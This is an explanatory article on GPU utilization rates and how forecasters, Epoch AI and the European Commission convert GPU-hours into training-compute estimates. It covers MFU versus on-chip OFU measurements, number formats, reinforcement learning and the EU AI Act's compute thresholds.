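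Attention explains almost all of the gap. In a language model, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so only half of the attention calculation is needed. DeepSeek's higher figure, equal to 432 TFLOP/s, includes the whole calculation, and the lower one, 385 TFLOP/s, includes only the necessary half. The two halves are equal, so each accounts for 47 TFLOP/s, the difference between the figures. Subtracting the necessary half from the lower figure leaves 338 TFLOP/s, or 34.2 percent of the peak, close to the 34.6 percent calculated from the published hours.

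All of these percentages use the BF16 peak, but DeepSeek trained the model largely in FP8, which has a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Against the FP8 peak, 34.6 percent utilization becomes 17.3 percent. Either rate gives the right training compute when paired with its own peak, but a forecaster who combined 35 percent with the FP8 peak would get 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct amount.

Switching to FP8 can lower utilization even as it speeds up training. Suppose a run at 30 percent of the BF16 peak becomes 1.4 times as fast after the switch. It now reaches 42 percent of the BF16 peak but only 21 percent of the FP8 peak, which is twice as high. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* keeps the BF16 peak as its denominator even for 4-bit training, and notes that the result measures training speed rather than how fully the 4-bit circuits are used.

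Real runs usually mix number formats because some operations need more precision. For such runs, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak by dividing the total number of operations by the time the chip would take to do them at each format's peak speed. If nine-tenths of the operations on an H100 were in FP8 and one-tenth in BF16, the effective peak would be about 1,800 TFLOP/s, and DeepSeek-V3's utilization would be 19 percent.

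### Measuring utilization on the chip

Every rate so far depends on someone counting a model's operations correctly. Pedersen and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't, which they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU). It uses two readings that NVIDIA's data-center GPUs provide while they run:

OFU = share of clock cycles with active Tensor Cores × (actual clock speed / maximum clock speed)

If the Tensor Cores are active in 40 percent of cycles and the clock runs at 1,464 MHz out of a maximum of 1,830 MHz, OFU is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32 percent. The calculation requires no knowledge of the model. Unlike PyProf, the profiler in Hobbhahn's experiment, these counters record what the chip is doing.

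To test the measure, the NVIDIA team ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format. The sizes determine the number of operations, so the true utilization was known. On an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, OFU was off by 1.9 percentage points on average and was usually too high. GPUs process matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros, and the counters count this padding as work. Correcting for the padding reduced the average error to 0.06 points. On the GB200, the corrected error was about one point.

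OFU and MFU agreed less well on the 608 real jobs. The two averages were almost identical, at 25.0 and 25.1 percent, but for individual jobs the measures differed by 6.2 points on average, and their correlation was only 0.53. The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.78, which excludes 82 jobs whose software had miscounted operations. The team found these errors by examining the jobs with the largest disagreements, so removing those jobs was bound to raise the correlation. For about one in six of the remaining jobs, the measures still differed by more than 10 points. They agreed much better in a month of pretraining on 6,144 GPUs, where their averages for 174 separate jobs had a correlation of 0.98.

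The miscounts were large. One job trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 288 GPUs. Its reported MFU of 54.27 percent made it look like one of the most efficient jobs on NVIDIA's clusters, but the counters showed 25.58 percent. The model compressed the data for each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but Megatron-LM calculated the experts' operations as if they received all 2,048. This made the total operation count about three times too high. The corrected MFU was 18.45 percent, about seven points below the counters' figure, and padding or recomputation may explain some of that gap.

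In another case, Megatron-LM treated every layer of a model with several layer types as ordinary attention followed by a dense network. It reported an MFU of 24.51 percent, compared with 15.56 percent from the counters. After the software was corrected, the two figures agreed to within a percentage point in later runs of a similar model. Outsiders cannot detect such errors from a published MFU. A forecaster who multiplied the earlier figure of 54.27 percent by that job's GPU-hours would have overestimated its training compute threefold.

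OFU can't replace MFU in such estimates because the counters include repeated operations as well as useful ones. For this reason, they gave 34 percent for the video-generation model when its software reported 26 percent. They also count steps that a run later loses in a crash. Converting OFU into FLOP still requires knowing the number format, since 30 percent on an H100 means 297 TFLOP/s in BF16 but 594 in FP8. Only people with access to the cluster can measure OFU, and they can't tell from a low reading alone what caused it.

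## How do forecasters and regulators turn GPU-hours into training compute?

Outsiders rarely know what utilization a training run achieved, so they have to assume a rate. The default rates began as rough judgments. They now also affect cost estimates and whether a model counts as large enough to fall under European law.

### Default rates since 2018

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), a study of growth in training compute, assumed 33 percent utilization for training on multiple GPUs. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines (2020) assumed 10 percent for developers who don't try hard to optimize and 25 percent for large projects that do. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's figures were subjective estimates.

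Epoch AI's 2022 guide, which Hobbhahn co-wrote, recommends assuming 30 percent utilization for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. Its evidence includes these earlier assumptions, Hobbhahn's range of 0.3 to 0.75, and the published rates of GPT-3 and other large models. It also cites Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who suggested that large language models could reach about 40 percent on A100s. Language models get the lower default because a large model has to send data between chips, while a small one may fit in a single chip's memory. Both defaults are still judgments, since the guide doesn't calculate them from the evidence, but they are better informed than the earlier ones.

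Epoch AI now puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30 to 50 percent. If a developer doesn't report a rate, Epoch AI estimates one from comparable models of about the same period.

### How errors carry through

Epoch AI estimated that training Image GPT took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 30 percent utilization, the low end of its usual range of 30 to 40 percent. It chose the low end because the V100 reaches its 16-bit peak only on its Tensor Cores, which run at full speed only if the network meets certain conditions, such as having dimensions that are multiples of eight. Assuming 50 percent would give 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, 1.7 times as much. If true utilization is between 30 and 50 percent, a forecaster who assumes 39 percent will be off by a factor of 1.3 at most.

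Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical AI model for a week on one V100, but not which format they used or whether the Tensor Cores were active. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. At 30 percent utilization of the Tensor Core peak, a week on a V100 comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and an estimate four times lower would be 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

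The format matters even more when the developer doesn't name the chip. In that case, the 2022 guide substitutes the average peak of the chips used in that year's papers. For 2018, the average is 9.37 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 110 TFLOP/s in FP16, so the choice of format changes the estimate almost twelvefold.

The guide recommends assuming FP32 for models trained before 2019 and a 16-bit format for large models from companies, which have engineers to optimize their training. For academic work, it suggests assuming the default of whatever software the researchers used, because most of the PhD students consulted for the guide hadn't tried to optimize anything. This is sensible, but the guide also repeats Hobbhahn's mistaken claim that PyTorch switches to FP16 automatically, so a forecaster who followed it would probably use too high a peak FLOP/s for many university projects.

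Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence ratings, each of which stands for a 90 percent confidence interval:

| Rating | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Only the utilization rate is missing |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Other details are ambiguous too, as for MedBERT |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are rough guesses, as for GPT-4 |

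By this standard, an unknown utilization rate is a fairly small problem on its own, but it multiplies with other errors. If a forecaster assumes a rate of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.3, and uses a peak FLOP/s figure that is double the correct one, the estimate will be 3.3 times the true value, which is outside the "Confident" interval.

Comparing the two estimation methods gives some idea of the typical error. Epoch AI's 2022 check covered only a few models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the methods for 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The developers of those 23 models had disclosed the details that both methods need, so the comparison is better evidence that the formulas work than that outsiders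 can guess a missing utilization rate.

### Why reinforcement learning needs its own rate

A single default rate works best when nearly all of the GPU time goes into pretraining. Developers now also use a lot of GPU time for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. An attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which the model generates one at a time. For each token, the chip reloads the weights but does little arithmetic with them, whereas in pretraining it processes all the tokens of a text at once. An hour of reinforcement learning therefore usually involves far fewer operations than an hour of pretraining on the same GPU.

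Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on often vague statements by xAI and on assumptions about how much more training Grok 4 received than Grok 3. From the GPU-hours, Epoch AI calculated that the training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. Unlike these calculations, converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires a utilization rate.

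H100s running at their BF16 peak for 246 million GPU-hours would perform 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who assumed 40 percent utilization throughout would get 3.5 × 10²⁶. But suppose that half of the hours went into reinforcement learning at 8 percent utilization, a fifth of the pretraining figure. Average utilization would then be 24 percent and the total 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a sixth of it from reinforcement learning.

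The factor of five is a guess based on prices. xAI charges five times as much for a token Grok 4 generates as for one it reads, and a company selling access to a model pays for GPU time however few operations the GPU performs. Prices also depend on what customers will pay, so this is weak evidence. The ratio will also vary with hardware. Newer systems such as NVIDIA's GB200 racks let more GPUs share a large model over fast links, which should make generation more efficient.

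Counting operations is difficult here too. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so an estimator needs to know how many tokens the model generated, including those in attempts the developer threw away. Generation can account for most of the total. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move but only 10¹¹ to train on it. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the operations.

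### From compute back to cost

Forecasters also use the GPU-time formula in reverse. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimated what the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had spent on training the models they released. They started from each model's training compute:

cost = training compute / (peak FLOP/s × utilization rate × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

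They assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Their utilization range is lower than Epoch AI's usual one because they assumed the companies used H800s, which, according to Denain and Wu, match the H100's peak but have less memory and network bandwidth. But DeepSeek-V3's published GPU-hours imply nearly 35 percent utilization on the same chip, so the top of their range may be too low for a well-optimized run.

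When converting FLOP into GPU-hours, a lower utilization rate gives a larger estimate. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP would need 1.9 million GPU-hours at 15 percent utilization, but only 0.8 million at 35 percent. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $3.7 million or $1.6 million. The calculation also needs a FLOP figure that wasn't itself derived from GPU-hours. If a forecaster converted GPU-hours into FLOP at 40 percent utilization and then converted the FLOP back at 23 percent, the number of GPU-hours would grow by about three-quarters only because the two rates differ.

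For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, without explaining the difference. The geometric midpoints are 10 and 3.2 percent, so the same amount of reinforcement learning would take about three times as many GPU-hours under the second range. Both ranges are well below the one for pretraining, consistent with the rates under 10 percent that EngGPT2's developers measured in post-training.

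They also used a questionable peak for MiniMax-M2, the one model in their sample trained in FP8. They assumed 1,513 TFLOP/s, but the FP8 peak corresponding to the H800's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s is 1,979 TFLOP/s. This alone raises the model's estimated GPU-hours by 31 percent.

Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In each one, they applied the same pretraining utilization rate to every model because they assumed that utilization depends mostly on market conditions at the time. This keeps errors for individual models from canceling out, so the uncertainty in the total stays large. They estimated that final training runs made up 22.6 percent of MiniMax's spending on compute for research and development, and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI was 9.6 percent. It is fairly safe to conclude that final runs were a minority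 of this spending, since MiniMax's share would exceed half only if the true utilization rates were less than half of the assumed ones, or if some other input were badly wrong.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably higher. Denain and Wu point out that research experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilization of its final training runs, those runs would account for about 18 percent of the FLOP, compared with 9.6 percent of the spending.

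### The European Commission's rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

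The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, also covers new guidance on general-purpose models, but the European Commission's page for the 2025 guidelines lists no amended version. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because it would otherwise capture too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

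Developers may estimate training compute by counting operations or from GPU time. For the second method, the European Commission gives the formula C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak FLOP/s of each chip and U is average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. All operations count equally, whatever their number format. Developers don't have to count recomputed activations, so they need to use model FLOP utilization (MFU), which excludes them, for U.

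The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgment, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. Using HFU by mistake could take up most of this margin, since the correct figure could be 25 percent below the reported one. If everything else was exact, an estimate that assumed 40 percent utilization would stay within the margin for true rates between 30 and 50 percent, but one that assumed 50 percent would miss it if the true rate was 30 percent. Developers should find the margin much easier to meet than outsiders would, because they can measure their own utilization.

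Near a threshold, even an acceptable error can put an estimate on the wrong side. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵. Small differences in utilization can also determine whether a run crosses the threshold. In BF16, a run of 8 million H100-hours comes to just under 10²⁵ FLOP at 35 percent utilization and just over it at 36 percent.

The GPU-hours must also cover the right activities. For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they later discard. They can leave out model evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that the new one learns from. A developer that generated a lot of synthetic data would need a separate, lower utilization rate for those hours, for the same reason as in reinforcement learning.

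### Checking the Commission's examples

To justify the 10²³ threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models, most with roughly one to four billion parameters. It counted operations for six of them and used GPU-hours for the other two, Models B and H. For both, it assumed 50 percent utilization, the top of Epoch AI's typical range, without giving a reason.

Model B generates images and took 200,000 A100 GPU-hours to train. At a peak of 300 TFLOP/s per GPU and 50 percent utilization, its training compute is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. At 30 percent utilization it would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, well below. The model exceeds the threshold only if its utilization was above 46 percent, and the Commission didn't know the actual rate.

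Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The Commission gives Model H's training compute as 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the highest figure of the eight. This is hard to believe because, by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, a model of this size would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. None of the other language models trained on more than 36 trillion. Even with 36 trillion tokens, Model H would have used only 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilization of 16 percent.

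The Commission doesn't identify Model H, but it may be Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. If it is, and if the model has about 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, operation counting gives 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure. That would make Model H the lowest of the eight instead of the highest, and the implied utilization would be only 5 percent.

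Small size alone doesn't explain such a low rate, since the Neurograf models of similar size reached about 50 percent on four H100s. Distillation might explain part of it. The small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, so the larger model has to process the training text as well. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP per token for its forward pass, more than twice what it takes to train the small model. If the 370,000 hours included running such a model on all 9 trillion tokens, the total would be 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the utilization 16 percent, still only a third of the rate the Commission assumed.

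The 10²³ threshold doesn't depend on Model H, because five of the six estimates from operation counting are also above it. But Model H shows how far off a GPU-time estimate can be when someone applies a standard rate to GPU-hours without knowing what the GPUs were doing.

### Which method should regulators prefer?

Epoch AI prefers operation counting for its database, while Erben and colleagues recommend the GPU-time method for regulation. Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, two of the study's four authors, also co-wrote Epoch AI's 2022 guide. The two recommendations are compatible because Epoch AI usually has to guess the utilization rate, while a regulator can ask the developer for the measured rate.

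Erben and colleagues chose the GPU-time method because it is simple, works for any training technique, and lets developers keep their architecture and the size of their training data secret. It works even for complicated procedures that no simple formula covers, such as AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Regulators might be able to check the hardware figures against public information about a company's computing clusters, or with help from cloud providers.

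Utilization is harder to check this way. A regulator that knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, still has to trust the company's figure for U, and a company just above a threshold would have a reason to report a low one. The study therefore also recommends that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap can prompt a closer look. It also suggests comparing the reported compute with the model's benchmark scores, since an unusually capable model may have used more compute than its developer declared.

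GPU time also works poorly for rules that exclude particular activities. Erben and colleagues note that if a GPU runs two programs at once, its utilization can't be divided between them. A developer would have to run the excluded work on separate hardware, which could slow training down. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding specific techniques, but the Commission's guidelines exclude several. Operation counting handles such exclusions easily because it assigns every operation to a particular activity.

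If developers reported both estimates, regulators would need a way to combine them. The main text of the study proposes the geometric mean, and the annex proposes the harmonic mean, which is lower unless the two estimates are equal. The choice hardly matters when the estimates differ by the average factor of 1.4, since the results are 1.18 and 1.17 times the lower estimate. With a tenfold gap, as there may be for Model H, they are 3.2 and 1.8 times the lower estimate. A gap that large suggests that one of the inputs is wrong, and averaging would hide the error. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal, so developers can choose either estimation method if they document their assumptions.
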